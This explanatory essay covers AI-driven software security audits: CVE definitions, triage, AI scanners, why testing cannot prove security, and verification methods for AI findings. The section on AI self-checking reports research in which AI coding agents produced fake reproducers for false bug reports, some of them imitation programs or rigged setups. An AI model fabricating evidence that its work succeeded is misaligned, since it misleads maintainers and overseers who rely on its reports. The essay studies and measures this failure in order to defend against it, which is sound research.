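# Confirming That Software Is Vulnerable and Certifying That It Is Secure: What AI Security Audits Can Show

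## What does it mean to say that software is vulnerable, or that it is secure?

Software security deals with what an attacker can make a program do. Nearly every large program contains mistakes, and some of them let an outsider read private data, stop a service or take over a machine. People have searched for such mistakes for decades, by hand and with automatic tools. AI systems now do much of the searching, and they report suspected flaws faster than people can check them. The search is often done through a security audit, a systematic examination of a program's code that ends in a written report. Understanding such a report requires knowing a few terms, most of which can be introduced with one short function.

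### One missing check

The function below belongs to an imaginary server. A client sends a short text preceded by one byte that gives the text's length, and the server sends the text back. The code is in C, where the programmer must keep every read inside the right piece of memory.

```c
/* msg:      one length byte, then the text
   received: how many bytes arrived; msg is exactly this long
   reply:    has room for 255 bytes */
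size_t echo(const unsigned char *msg, size_t received,
            unsigned char *reply)
{
    size_t length = msg[0];
    memcpy(reply, msg + 1, length);  /* copy text into the reply */
    return length;                   /* server sends this many bytes */
}
```

An honest client sends the number 5 and then "hello", six bytes in all, and gets "hello" back. A dishonest client sends the same five letters with 255 in front. The function never compares that number with `received`, so it copies the five letters and then the 250 bytes that happen to lie behind them in memory, and the server sends out the lot. Those bytes may be rubbish, or they may include another user's password. One line at the top of the function cures it:

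```c
    if (received == 0 || msg[0] > received - 1) return 0;
```

The standard name for this mistake is a buffer over-read. Its entry in MITRE's public catalogue of software weaknesses, *CWE-126*, has code very similar to `echo` as its first example and lists Heartbleed among the real cases. Heartbleed was a flaw in OpenSSL, a very widely used encryption library, that became public in 2014. A false length made a server return memory that could include its private keys.

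A *bug* is any behaviour of a program that its makers did not intend, such as `echo` sending out 250 stray bytes. A *vulnerability* is a bug that lets an attacker do something the system is supposed to prevent. Whether `echo` has one depends on facts outside the code. It does on a public server with many users, but not on a hobbyist's machine whose only client is the hobbyist, because there the same code produces garbled replies from which nobody gains anything.

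The official definition includes this dependence. CVE is the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, and *a CVE* is one numbered entry in it. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), a vulnerability involves "the violation of an explicit or implicit security policy", and behaviour without any security impact should not count as one. Under the same rules, the organisations that assign CVE numbers are to accept a supplier's judgement that its own product has a vulnerability. Whether a flaw counts as a vulnerability therefore depends partly on the software's maker, and makers decide differently. The May 2026 security fixes in Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed* include three CVEs, all rated "Important" by Microsoft, for flaws in which a crafted network packet makes Windows follow a null pointer, an address that points nowhere. The maintainers of curl,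 a program and library that transfers data over networks, probably would not accept a vulnerability report that a hostile server can crash curl in the same way. Both positions are reasonable. The Windows flaws are in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where a crash can stop the whole machine. The curl project expects applications to cope with an ordinary crash, and a hostile server can cause as much trouble by stalling.

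A *reproducer* is an input or script that makes the reported misbehaviour happen again on someone else's machine. For `echo`, it is the six-byte message with 255 in front. The stray bytes can look like any other data, so the person who runs the reproducer usually also wants an *oracle*, an automatic check for whether a run went wrong. A common one for C is LLVM's *AddressSanitizer*, which adds checks to the program at compilation and reports any read or write outside the proper bounds, but makes the program run about half as fast. An *exploit* goes further than a reproducer and gives the attacker a concrete gain. For `echo`, it might be a script that sends the false message ten thousand times and searches the replies for passwords.

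*Severity* expresses how much harm a vulnerability could do and how easily. The curl project uses four levels. Low is for problems that are very hard or unlikely to trigger. Medium is for problems that are somewhat easier to trigger but usually need something else to go wrong too. High means serious real-world impact without much difficulty. Critical means that a stranger on the network can take over the system in a common configuration. The same kind of mistake can receive very different severity ratings. Heartbleed, a buffer over-read, scores 7.5 out of 10 on CVSS, the most common numerical scale. In October 2026 curl (2026) published CVE-2026-107928, another buffer over-read, and rated it Low because it leaks information only during one type of upload with one particular encryption library.

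### Counting right and wrong reports

*Triage* is the work of deciding whether a report is true, whether it is a security matter and how severe it is. Suppose the imaginary server contains four vulnerabilities, including the one in `echo`, and a bug finder files five reports, each about a different place in the code. Triage correctly accepts three. The other two are *false positives*, reports of a vulnerability where there is none. The fourth vulnerability, which no report mentions, is a *false negative*. The *confirmation rate*, the share of reports that triage accepts as vulnerabilities, is three in five, or 60%. The *recall*, the share of the vulnerabilities present that the finder reports, is three in four, or 75%. Anyone with the triage records can calculate the confirmation rate, but calculating recall requires knowing how many vulnerabilities are present, which is generally unknown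 for real software.

Even the simpler figure needs care, because people mean different things by "confirmed". Anthropic (2026), the AI company behind the Claude models, runs a large programme that searches open-source software for vulnerabilities. By 2 November 2026, outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of its findings and confirmed 94.2% of them. According to the glossary in Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), this rate includes duplicates and "won't fix" findings, which are real bugs that the maintainer is unlikely to address, for example because they involve an attack that the project was not designed to resist.

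Three days later, Anthropic's scanning service sent the curl project 45 claimed vulnerabilities. The maintainers accepted five, or 11.1%, according to *curl on OSS-Scanner*, a post on curl maintainer Daniel Stenberg's blog, daniel.haxx.se. They judged 36 of the others to be real bugs with no significant security consequence and three not to be bugs at all. The fix suggested for the remaining one would have introduced the vulnerability it warned of. Many of the 36 would probably have counted as true positives under Anthropic's definition. The curl team had also just raised its threshold for a Low severity rating, so the two percentages differ by more than the quality of the findings alone would explain.

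### The people involved, and the life of one report

Maintainers are responsible for a software project, and in open source they are often unpaid volunteers. Reporters find flaws and tell the maintainers. They include academics, hobbyists, professional researchers, and lately many people with an AI subscription. Bug bounty programmes pay reporters for valid findings, usually more for severe ones. Audit firms examine code for a fee. Six of them also do triage for Anthropic, which means reproducing each issue, judging whether it is real and how severe it is, and writing the report that goes to the maintainer. AI laboratories build the models and now also report flaws on a large scale.

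Suppose `echo` were part of curl, where a hostile server could use it to read a user's memory, and a researcher noticed it in November 2026. The researcher writes a description, attaches the six-byte reproducer and makes a first guess at the severity. If the guess is Low or Medium, the report goes into curl's public issue tracker on GitHub, where a maintainer tags it as awaiting assessment. The team and any outsiders who want to join then work out what it takes to trigger the bug and what an attacker could get from it. After that, the tag changes to Low, Medium or "none", which means it is just a bug. Anyone with a good argument can have the verdict reconsidered.

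The maintainers fix the bug whatever the verdict. For a confirmed vulnerability, they also write an advisory, which describes the mistake, the versions it affects and who found it. The curl project is allowed to assign its own CVE numbers, so it gives the vulnerability one and publishes it with the advisory on the day it ships the first release with the fix. Stenberg (2025) explained in *From suspicion to published curl CVE* that releases normally come every eight weeks, so the wait is at most 56 days.

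The curl team keeps a report private, on a platform called HackerOne, if the flaw looks High or Critical in severity, because the description alone would help attackers. The team prepares the repair privately, warns the makers of operating systems no more than seven days before the release, and adds the repair to the public code no more than 48 hours before the release. It recently gave a High rating to a flaw that, under rare conditions, could let a malicious server run its own code on the machine of someone uploading a file to it. A researcher at Anthropic had found the flaw with the company's scanner.

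Much of this procedure is new. In September 2025, Stenberg counted three or four security reports a week. The team handled them all privately, and successful reporters could claim a bounty from an outside fund. The curl project now offers no rewards, and since 26 October 2026 it has handled less severe vulnerabilities publicly so that more people might help. On daniel.haxx.se, Stenberg attributes the change entirely to the flood of reports. The project had received hundreds within a few months, all involving AI to some degree.

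### How an AI bug finder works in 2026

Microsoft has published a fairly full description of its own scanner, code-named MDASH. It consists of more than 100 specialised agents, which are language models that work in a loop with tools so that they can open files, run programs and act on the results. The agents draw on several models. A top model handles the demanding reasoning, smaller and cheaper ones handle the high-volume debates, and a second top model provides an independent assessment. MDASH works in five stages, which can be illustrated with `echo`.

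In the first stage, the system indexes the code and analyzes its change history to map the attack surface, the places where outside data enters. `echo` would be on that map, since its message arrives from the network. Next, auditor agents go through the code one path at a time and write down suspected flaws with their evidence. One of them might note that nothing compares the length byte with `received`.

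Then a different group of agents debates each suspicion. One might object that the code calling `echo` has already checked the length and that, if so, the flaw is unreachable. Another would then read the calling code. Microsoft considers a suspicion more credible if the debaters fail to refute it. The system then merges duplicates, for instance by grouping findings that the same patch would fix, because two auditors may well have found the missing check from different starting points.

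In the last stage, an agent tries to prove the remaining findings by constructing an input that should trigger the flaw, here the six-byte message, and running the program on it with a checker such as AddressSanitizer. Microsoft does this only "where the bug class admits it", so some findings are supported only by argument. Building the input can also take specialist knowledge. For one Windows component that reads log files, Microsoft's engineers wrote an add-on that builds log files with exactly the right structure. The surviving findings go into a single report.

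Few real cases are as plain as `echo`. One flaw the scanner found was in the Windows service that negotiates encrypted connections. Two network packets could make the service release the same block of memory twice, which on many machines would have let a stranger run code with the highest privileges. The mistake was spread over six source files and wasn't visible in any one of them. The best evidence was another place in the same code where a programmer had done the same operation correctly. Because flaws can span files like this, splitting the code into pieces is only the first step, and the work goes to many agents that compare their findings.

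Language models' success rate on CyberGym, a benchmark of 1,507 known flaws in open-source software, rose from under 20% in early 2025 to over 85% in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). In the standard setting, the model gets a rough description of the flaw and has to trigger it, which is easier than finding it unaided. But AI tools also find new flaws. Microsoft's scanner found sixteen of the CVEs in the company's May 2026 fixes, four of them Critical. iTnews' *Microsoft's MDASH AI vulnerability scanner finds four critical Windows RCEs* pointed out that Microsoft did not say how many candidates it had to go through to get those sixteen.

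By early November, Anthropic's models had produced 37,966 candidate vulnerabilities. The company had reported 5,087 findings to 680 open-source projects, and to its knowledge 629 had been patched. Anthropic says the speed of the process depends on human review. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw findings to 99 checked reports for six projects.

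Access to AI security audits is spreading quickly. Anthropic has offered free periodic scans to open-source projects since October 2026, and OpenAI has a comparable initiative called Daybreak. Neowin's *Microsoft unveils MDASH, a multi-model agentic AI system that beats Anthropic's Mythos* mentions Daybreak alongside Microsoft's initiative.

### Two kinds of claim

Someone who calls the original `echo` vulnerable is claiming that a particular input breaks it, and anybody can test the claim by sending those six bytes to the server. Finding such an input may take great skill, but Ciocarlie, Grosse and colleagues (2026) observe in *Rising From the Ashes* that checking whether a finished exploit works usually takes little effort and leaves little room for dispute.

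Calling the repaired `echo` secure means that no input breaks it. That claim covers every message any client could ever send, and it means little until someone has defined what counts as breaking. A *clean report*, an audit result that lists no vulnerabilities, is easy to read as a claim that the software is secure, but it includes no input that a reader could send to the server to check that claim. What does it take to check that software is vulnerable, or that it is secure, and can running the program ever be enough to show the second?

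## Why does one exploit prove a flaw when no number of tests proves there is none?

Running a program can be enough to show that it is vulnerable. Showing that it is secure by testing alone would require trying every possible input, which is impossible for nearly all real software.

The difference comes from the logical form of the two claims. Given a list of forbidden states, such as having read memory outside the message, B(x) means "input x leads to a forbidden state". Here x may be a whole series of messages, since attackers can send as many as they like. "Vulnerable" means ∃x B(x), "for some x, B(x)", so one example, called a witness, proves it. The six-byte message is a witness for the original `echo`. "Secure" means ∀x ¬B(x), "for all x, not B(x)". A harmless run on one input rules out only that input as a witness and, by itself, provides no information about the others.

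### Trying every input

In *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970), the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra wrote, "Program testing can be used to show the presence of bugs ..." He drew this conclusion from an argument about hardware. His university had a machine with a circuit for multiplying two 27-bit integers. There are 2⁵⁴ possible pairs, about 18 quadrillion, and one multiplication took tens of microseconds, so trying them all would have taken more than 10,000 years. The machine would perform only a tiny share of those multiplications in its working life, but nobody could know in advance which ones, so all of them had to be right. A test on a sample might miss whole classes of critical cases.

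Today's hardware is fast enough to test every input in this example. At a billion multiplications per second, one processor core could try all 2⁵⁴ pairs in about seven months, and a thousand cores would need five hours. But a function of two 64-bit numbers, the usual size today, has 2¹²⁸ inputs, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. A billion machines each trying a billion inputs per second would need about 11 trillion years, nearly 800 times the age of the universe. Two 64-bit numbers fill only 16 bytes, while a message to `echo` can be 256 bytes long, and there are 2²⁰⁴⁸ different messages of that length alone.

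Dijkstra's "never" is a little too strong. As *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out, a tester can try every input if there are few enough, and tests settle the question for the inputs tested. A function that takes a single byte and depends on nothing else has only 256 inputs, and a loop can test them all in an instant.

Good bug finders use information about the program to choose inputs. If a flaw appears only for one particular 64-bit value, a billion random tries per second would take about 585 years on average to hit it, whereas someone who reads the code may see the value written there. *Fuzzing*, running a program on very many generated inputs and watching for failures, also works much better when the fuzzer tracks which parts of the code each input reaches. These methods improve the odds of finding a witness, but failing to find one still doesn't prove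 that none exists. *Fundamental Challenges in Cybersecurity and a Philosophy of Vulnerability-Guided Hardening* (Böhme, 2024) gives the example of Suricata, an open-source system for detecting network intrusions. People had fuzzed it for years before a careful manual audit found a division by zero, in a single line, that could have let an attacker stop the service.

Dijkstra argued that testing is hopeless as long as the tester treats the mechanism as a black box, so one has to look inside. This is easy to do for the repaired `echo`, and the following argument covers every possible message, though there are far too many to test. After the new line, `received` is at least 1 and the length byte is at most `received - 1`. The copy starts at the second byte of the message and takes the number of bytes given by the length byte, so it never reads past the last byte received. It also writes at most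 255 bytes, the largest number a single byte can hold, and `reply` has room for 255.

`echo` is one small function, and real programs have thousands. Dijkstra estimated that if each of N components is correct with probability p, the whole program is correct with probability of roughly pᴺ. With 10,000 components that are each 99.9% likely to be correct, that is about 1 in 22,000. The formula treats mistakes as independent, which they aren't quite, but it shows why someone can be fairly sure of every component and still have almost no confidence in the whole program.

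### Why no program can check all programs

No tool can correctly determine, for every program, whether that program can read out of bounds. Rice (1953), in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, proved a general result, now called Rice's theorem, which implies that no program can decide, for all programs, any non-trivial question about what they compute. A question is non-trivial if the answer is yes for some programs and no for others.

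The reason goes back to the *halting problem*, the question of whether a given program, started on a given input, ever stops. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no program answers this correctly in every case. If one did, called `halts(p, i)`, somebody could write a program called `contrary` that takes a program p, runs `halts(p, p)`, and loops forever if the answer is yes but stops if it is no. When `contrary` is run on its own text, it stops if `halts` answered that it wouldn't and loops if `halts` answered that it would, so `halts` is wrong in both cases.

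Now suppose that somebody has built the perfect memory checker, `can_overread(p)`. To find out whether some program a halts on an input i, one would write a new program t:

```text
t(msg):
    simulate a on input i, and throw the result away
    run the original echo on msg
```

The simulation checks every memory access, so it can't over-read anything itself. If a runs forever on i, t never reaches its last line and never over-reads. If a stops, t runs the broken `echo`, and the six-byte message makes it over-read. So t can over-read exactly when a halts on i, which means `can_overread` would solve the halting problem. No program can do that, so nobody can build `can_overread`. Replacing the last line with some other misbehaviour, such as printing a password, gives the same result for that misbehaviour.

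Rice's theorem rules out any single method that works for all programs, but it doesn't rule out a proof for any particular program, and the repaired `echo` has one. An automatic checker can avoid wrong answers if it is allowed to give up on some programs. If it must always answer, it will miss real flaws in some programs or raise false alarms about others.

The asymmetry between the two claims would remain even with unlimited time. A searcher who tries all inputs, switching between runs so that an endless one can't block the rest, will eventually find an input that exposes the flaw if one exists. If none exists, the search never ends, and the searcher can never tell that continuing is pointless. No matching method can eventually find a proof for every safe program, because running the two searches side by side would then decide every case, which is impossible. Whatever proof system people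 adopt, there will be some safe programs whose safety it can't prove.

Strictly speaking, none of this applies to real computers, because their memory is finite and one could in principle trace every state they can be in. But a kilobyte of memory has 2⁸¹⁹² possible states, so tracing them all runs into the same problem as exhaustive testing.

Programmers can avoid this problem in practice because they need proofs only for the programs they write, and they can write those with a proof in mind. In *The Humble Programmer*, Dijkstra recommended letting "correctness proof and program grow hand in hand" because adding a proof afterwards is a lot of extra work.

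### Rules that no evidence can overturn

So far we have assumed that somebody supplied the list of forbidden states. In everyday use, "secure" has a vaguer meaning, roughly that nothing bad will happen. Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, examined what evidence could count for or against such claims.

Herley (2016) notes in *Unfalsifiability of security claims* that a successful attack shows that a system was insecure, but no observation shows that a system is secure, because a successful attack may still come. Herley had used a password of six lowercase letters at a major online retailer for fifteen years without incident, but this doesn't prove that the password is safe. The same asymmetry makes any rule of the form "you must do X to be secure" impossible to refute, whatever X is, because refuting it would require showing that a system that doesn't do X is secure. The claim that X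 is *sufficient* for security can be refuted by one successful attack on a system that does X.

Herley concludes that countermeasures can only accumulate, because a new attack, or even an imagined one, is a reason to add a measure, but no possible observation is a reason to drop one. His main example is passwords. To follow the advice to use a different password for every account, someone with 100 accounts and random 40-bit passwords would have to memorise 4,525 bits, equivalent to the first 1,362 digits of π.

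Weaker claims, such as "X improves security", have much the same problem. Passengers on ships with and without lifeboats have identical experiences until a ship sinks, so equal outcomes don't show that lifeboats are useless. Herley proposes stating the conditions under which equal outcomes would count against the measure. A rule that every project must use an AI scanner to be secure gives no such conditions. A prediction that projects using the scanner will suffer fewer successful attacks over the next two years is more useful because it could turn out to be false.

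An obvious reply is that the word "secure" is incomplete by itself. "Security is only meaningful with respect to a threat model," Garret (2016) wrote in *The Laws (was the principles) of secure information systems design*. A threat model describes the attacker and what the attacker can do. With a threat model and a *specification*, a precise statement of what the program must and must not do, the claim becomes one that people can prove or refute, such as "No message makes the repaired `echo` read outside `msg`." The German research centre CISPA bases a research programme on this idea. Its *Reliable Security Guarantees* describes how precise models of system and attacker make it possible to eliminate entire classes of attack.

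A reader made a similar objection under Schneier's blog post *The Unfalsifiability of Security Claims* (2016), pointing out that a programming language with overflow checks guarantees that there are no buffer overflows. Herley replied in the comments and largely agreed. People can prove that a system has certain properties or lacks certain flaws, but they can't test the belief that every system needs those properties.

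The reply therefore succeeds for the kind of claim that matters most in an audit. "This program withstands this attacker" is a claim of sufficiency, so an attack can refute it and a proof can support it. Herley's argument still applies to the choice of attacker. If a proof wrongly assumes that attackers can't do something, a successful attack will eventually expose the mistake. But if it wrongly assumes that they can do something, such as steal the file of scrambled passwords, nothing will ever reveal that the precaution was unnecessary.

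The claim that measures only accumulate seems too strong, though. The security writer Schneier called Herley's thesis "both true and not true" because people can compare measures by cost and benefit, even if it is hard. Herley's own example also suggests that the claim is too strong. In IEEE's interview *Cormac Herley Rethinks How We Measure Cybercrime's Impact and Cybersecurity's Effectiveness* (2017), he complained that it had taken decades to discover that much of the advice on passwords was wrong. But people did discover it, without ever observing a perfectly secure account.

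Spring, Moore and Pym (2017) raise a more philosophical objection in *Practicing a Science of Security*. They consider falsification, the philosopher Karl Popper's test of a scientific theory, an outdated standard, and would rather judge security research by how well it gathers observations and explains mechanisms. That may well answer the charge that the field is unscientific. But the asymmetry comes from the logical difference between claiming that some attack works and claiming that all attacks fail, which does not depend on Popper.

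### How guarantees fail, and what to do about it

Even a security claim with a stated attacker and a specification can fail on a real machine. Böhme, of the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy, lists nine obstacles to reliable statements about security. The obstacles concern which properties people choose to check, how they reason, and the people and incentives around the software.

Sometimes the specification leaves out a property that nobody thought of. Google added an image-cropping tool to Android in 2018, and in 2023 researchers found that the part cropped out stayed in the file. A user who had cropped the number off a picture of a credit card might still have sent the number. The tool had passed its makers' checks, but they apparently hadn't checked that cropping deletes anything. Knowing the right property isn't always enough, because someone has to turn it into a rule that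 a machine can check. For example, "Attackers must not run their own code" may become a list of forbidden system calls, and an attacker can then use one that isn't on the list.

Other failures come from differences between the program people reason about and the machine that runs it. The short proof for `echo` assumes that the processor keeps the data passed to `memcpy` private. In 2023 a researcher published Zenbleed, a flaw in some AMD processors that let anyone able to run code on the same physical machine read data passed to basic functions, including `memcpy`. On such a processor, the repaired `echo` could have leaked its users' texts even though every step of the proof was correct. Researchers have also broken formally verified systems through mistaken assumptions of this kind.

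There is also no natural place to stop checking. A proof about source code relies on the compiler, which turns the source into machine instructions. In his Turing Award lecture, Ken Thompson described how a compiler could insert a vulnerability into other programs, and into every later version of itself, without a trace in its source code. A system may also look secure only because nobody has had a reason to attack it, so Böhme's *How to Solve Cybersecurity Once and For All* (2025) warns that software with many known CVEs may be much more secure than software with none.

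Böhme concludes that one must generally assume that any sufficiently large software system has exploitable flaws. This is a reasonable working assumption, given that one person broke into Chrome, Firefox, Safari and Edge at the Pwn2Own hacking contest in 2024. But it isn't a theorem, and Rice's result doesn't imply it. It is also unfalsifiable in Herley's sense, because refuting it would require showing that a large system has no such flaws, and even then a defender of the claim could say the system wasn't "sufficiently large".

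Böhme's proposal builds on this conclusion but doesn't require it to be strictly true. It borrows from Popper and from Imre Lakatos, a philosopher who described how mathematicians improve theorems by finding counterexamples. Defenders protect software with some technique and then look for an attack that still works. When they find one, they repair the software, work out why the technique failed, and improve the technique so that it catches the most general form of that attack. Then they start again.

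Suppose an AI auditor had passed the original `echo`. Adding the missing line would repair only that function. Under Böhme's proposal, the team would also find out why the auditor missed the flaw. Perhaps it had assumed that a length field always matches the data that arrives. Correcting that assumption would help it audit every other function that reads a length from an untrusted sender. Böhme wants to treat formal proofs the same way, by attacking the real system after the proof succeeds and using each successful attack to correct the assumptions or the specification.

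Such a loop never proves that software has no flaws, but it can produce evidence of how much an attack costs. Böhme argues that if a company offers a reward for an exploit and nobody claims it, the software is secure to at least the value of the reward. That seems too generous, because it holds only if enough capable people tried and none of them had a better offer. Böhme himself reports brokers paying 2.5 to 3 million dollars for a complete attack on a phone. The evidence also becomes outdated, since a reward that went unclaimed before AI bug finders became good is weak evidence of what an attack costs now.

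### Three ways to support a claim of absence

Where trying every input is impossible, there are broadly three ways to support the claim that a program has no flaw of some kind.

One is to prove it relative to a model, as with the repaired `echo`. A proof covers every input, including those nobody would have thought to test, but it depends on its assumptions. For `echo`, these include the comments at the top of the code, which state that `received` is the true number of bytes and that `reply` has enough room. If another part of the server passes the wrong number, the server may leak even though the proof is still valid. More mathematics can't solve this problem, because how well a model matches reality "can only be tested empirically", as Herley and van Oorschot write in *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit*.

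Developers can also remove a whole bug class, a family of flaws with one cause, by building software so that the flaw can't occur. In a language that checks every memory access, the original `echo` would stop with an error on the dishonest message instead of sending stray bytes. This protects even functions that nobody has examined, which is useful in large programs. But it covers only that one class. The same server could still send one user's text to another by mistake, with every access in bounds. Most such languages also let programmers switch off the checks in places or call code written in C, and memory safety there depends on the programmer's care.

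The remaining way is to use the searches already made to estimate the probability that the software still has a flaw. This needs no proof and works on software as it stands, but the estimate is reliable only if the tests resemble the inputs the program will later receive. The original `echo` could answer a million messages without an error if every client stated the length correctly. That record would reasonably suggest that it almost never fails in ordinary use, but it would still fail the first time a client gave a false length.

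## How much does a working exploit or a reproduced crash settle?

The six-byte message triggers the flaw in the original `echo`, but the server doesn't crash when it responds, so someone still has to notice that the run went wrong. A tool can detect memory errors automatically, which is the main reason confirming a reported flaw can take minutes.

### Turning a wrong read into a crash

LLVM's AddressSanitizer, which its Google engineers described in 2012, keeps a record called *shadow memory*, in which one byte describes eight bytes of the program's own memory. A 0 means that the program may use all eight, a number k from 1 to 7 means that it may use only the first k, and a negative number means that it may use none. When the program allocates a block of memory, the tool puts a forbidden strip on either side of it. When the program frees the block, the tool marks the whole block as forbidden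 and delays its reuse. Before the program's reads and writes, the compiler adds a few instructions that check the shadow byte and stop the program if the access is not allowed.

Suppose the server stores the dishonest message in a block of exactly six bytes. The shadow byte is then 6, and a forbidden strip follows the block. The copy in `echo` starts at the second byte of the message and tries to read 255 bytes, so it enters forbidden memory at the block's seventh byte. The program stops and prints the type of error, the chain of function calls that led to it and the place where the program allocated the block. A maintainer can check the report without trusting the reporter, who may well be an AI system, by compiling the server with one extra option and sending it the six-byte message.

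False alarms are rare. LLVM's current documentation advises anyone who thinks they have one to look again, though it lists exceptions, such as when only part of a program has the extra checks. The absence of an alarm is much less informative. The checks can miss a read that jumps far past the end of one block and lands in another valid block, or a read from a freed block that the program has already reused.

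The tool also doesn't track whose data a block contains. If the server kept every message in the same 4,096-byte buffer, a false length would make it return what was left of an earlier user's message. AddressSanitizer would report nothing, because every read would stay inside the buffer.

### Letting an AI system check its own findings

An AI bug finder can run the same check before reporting a bug to anyone. In *Cheap to Hypothesize, Costly to Verify*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had agents submit each suspicious input to a separate server. The server ran the input on an instrumented program in a fresh, isolated environment, so an agent couldn't pass the check through persuasion. It told the agent only whether the run had failed and how many different crashes the agent had found so far.

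Agents that judge their own success do much worse. *AnyPoC* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, with models that are now about a year old, on 192 bug reports, half of them true and half false. The agents had to write a reproducer for each report or declare that none was possible. For the false reports, Claude Code produced a supposed reproducer 96% of the time and Codex 85%.

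Some of the invalid reproducers were separate programs that only imitated the target. For a false report about the repaired `echo`, someone could write a small program with its own copy of the function, minus the length check, and present the resulting crash as proof. Others relied on an unrealistic setup or failed with an error unrelated to the report.

AnyPoC divides the work among several agents. One checks the bug report's factual claims, and another builds the reproducer. A third, which can't see the builder's reasoning, decides what a real failure should look like, reruns everything in a fresh workspace and relies only on its own run. On 48 false reports from public bug trackers, AnyPoC rejected 40 with Claude and 47 with Codex, while the plain agents rejected 3 and 8. The results on the other 48 false reports are weaker evidence because the researchers picked them from reports that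 AnyPoC had already rejected.

The stricter check also discarded real bugs. Of the 96 true reports, AnyPoC rejected 28 with Claude and 33 with Codex, although it still produced more valid reproducers than the plain agents did. A failed attempt to reproduce a flaw is therefore weak evidence that the flaw isn't there. The stricter check may still be worthwhile for a team with far more reports than it can review. Zhao and colleagues started with about 2,700 raw reports on 12 large programs, and three people reduced them to 121 new bugs, 108 of which developers have confirmed.

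### When the test causes the crash

Even a crash in the real code can be the tester's fault. A library, a collection of functions for other programs to use, can't run by itself, so the tester writes a *harness*, a small program that calls the library's functions with generated data. Suppose a harness sends the repaired `echo` a 20-letter message with its length stated correctly, but gives `reply` room for only 10 bytes. AddressSanitizer will correctly report a write out of bounds. But the comment above the function requires room for 255 bytes, so the harness misused the function, and an application that provides the required room will never crash this way.

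AI systems that write harnesses often make this mistake. *FuzzAgent* (2026) compares four of them on 20 widely used libraries, counting only the crashes that each system labelled as library bugs. Three older systems were wrong in 84 of 89 cases, 315 of 316 and 435 of 439. The new system, FuzzAgent, was wrong in 26 of 128. It examines the program's state at the moment of the crash and looks up the library's rules in the documentation. The FuzzAgent team ran the competing systems itself, so the exact gap deserves some caution, but *Understanding Gaps in LLM Pipelines Towards Scalable Fuzzing Harness Generation* (2025) had already found the same problem. It reports that a system called HarnessAgent found 15 real bugs and 43 false crashes. The false crashes came from harnesses that called functions before the library was ready, freed memory that the library still owned, or passed arguments that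 made no sense.

Better models will probably remove many of these errors. When the *FuzzAgent* team gave 20 of its 26 mistakes to a newer model, the model correctly identified the harness as the cause in 14. The other six had passed the team's own review, and the team withdrew them only after hearing from maintainers. In one, the video library libvpx ran out of memory. The maintainers closed the report because the video format allows pictures of 65,536 by 65,536 pixels, so they expect enormous memory use. The documentation available to the agent didn't mention this. In two others the program did fail, but the maintainers considered the problem out of scope for the current release. Rerunning the reproducers would not have revealed what the maintainers expected or considered in scope.

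A reproducer that needs no harness is much stronger evidence. FuzzAgent found 21 bugs in libaom, another video library, and seven of them can be triggered through the library's own command-line tools with a crafted file or argument.

### Flaws that crash nothing

A server that accepts a forged login, or a program that misuses sound cryptography, may never access memory it shouldn't. In such cases there is no crash to look for, so someone has to define another way to tell that the run went wrong.

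*Chai* (Villa, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gets that sign by comparing programs that are supposed to do the same job. The Chai system tests libraries that check digital certificates, which a client uses to confirm that it is talking to the right server. It also tests libraries for JSON Web Tokens and SAML, two standard formats that services use to pass on proof that a user has logged in. Many independent libraries implement each standard, so when one accepts a message that the others reject, the difference should be investigated.

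Chai starts with a valid message and confirms that the libraries agree on it. An AI agent then proposes changes, such as altering the part that a signature covers. Ordinary code builds the altered message, so the same list of changes always gives the same bytes. Chai sends the altered message to every library and, if they disagree, sends it again to rule out chance. It then removes the changes one at a time, keeping only those that the disagreement depends on. A person reviews every report before it goes out.

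The team connected 47 libraries in eight programming languages. Chai produced 147 different patterns of acceptance and rejection with 1,500 altered certificates and $52.50 of model use. The best earlier tool produced 73 from about 500,000 certificates, but 43 of those were ones Chai missed.

The most serious flaw was in wolfSSL, an encryption library that runs on billions of devices. A server's certificate usually comes with intermediate certificates that should link it to an authority the client already trusts. To check a signature, wolfSSL temporarily added each intermediate certificate to its list of trusted issuers. If the chain did not reach a trusted authority, wolfSSL was supposed to remove the certificate, but it looked the certificate up by an optional label. If an attacker left the label out, the certificate stayed on the list. wolfSSL then accepted a chain that reached no trusted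 authority, while two other libraries rejected it. wolfSSL's developers reproduced the problem within about ninety minutes and have since fixed it.

Disagreement between two libraries proves less than a memory error, because they can differ without either being wrong. For example, the same web token can be written in several ways that decode to identical bytes. One library deliberately accepts them all, to stay compatible with existing tokens. An application built on that library stored its list of revoked tokens as text, so after a user logged out, changing one character made the old token work again. The library's choice is defensible, and the application's list would have worked with a stricter library. Villa and colleagues call such a case an *ambiguity* and search for applications that depend on the stricter behaviour.

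They report more than 100 vulnerabilities, but most are in applications and were still under investigation when they wrote. Preparing each disclosure took two to five hours of human work. The method can't detect a mistake that all the libraries share. It also needs several programs that do the same job, and the imaginary server with `echo` has no counterpart to compare it with.

### Proving what the attacker gains

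Another approach is to test what an attacker gains instead of whether the program has an error. *Antiproof* (Shakevsky, Villa and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a *proof of vulnerability*, which shows that a program breaks a security rule in isolation, from a *proof of exploitability*, which shows that an attacker gains a new capability on a running system. The paper's system, also called Antiproof, requires both.

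To check the second, a small trusted program creates a random secret in a test installation of the target. An AI agent then attacks the installation over the network. To prove it can read files, the agent must return a secret stored in a file. To prove it can run code, it must make the target execute a script that writes the secret to an agreed place. For a login bypass, a proxy reveals the secret only when a request reaches a protected page without a login. The agent has practically no chance of guessing the secret, so a made-up log or an imitation of the target fails. The check works for any type of flaw that gives the attacker the capability being tested. For `echo`, one could plant a random password in the server's memory and accept only a script that returns it.

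Shakevsky and colleagues scanned 50 open-source projects with 136 million lines of code for $2,828:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 17,574 |
| Accepted proofs of vulnerability | 1,212 |
| Accepted proofs of exploitability | 510 |
| Findings selected for human review and disclosure | 100 |
| CVEs so far | 12 |

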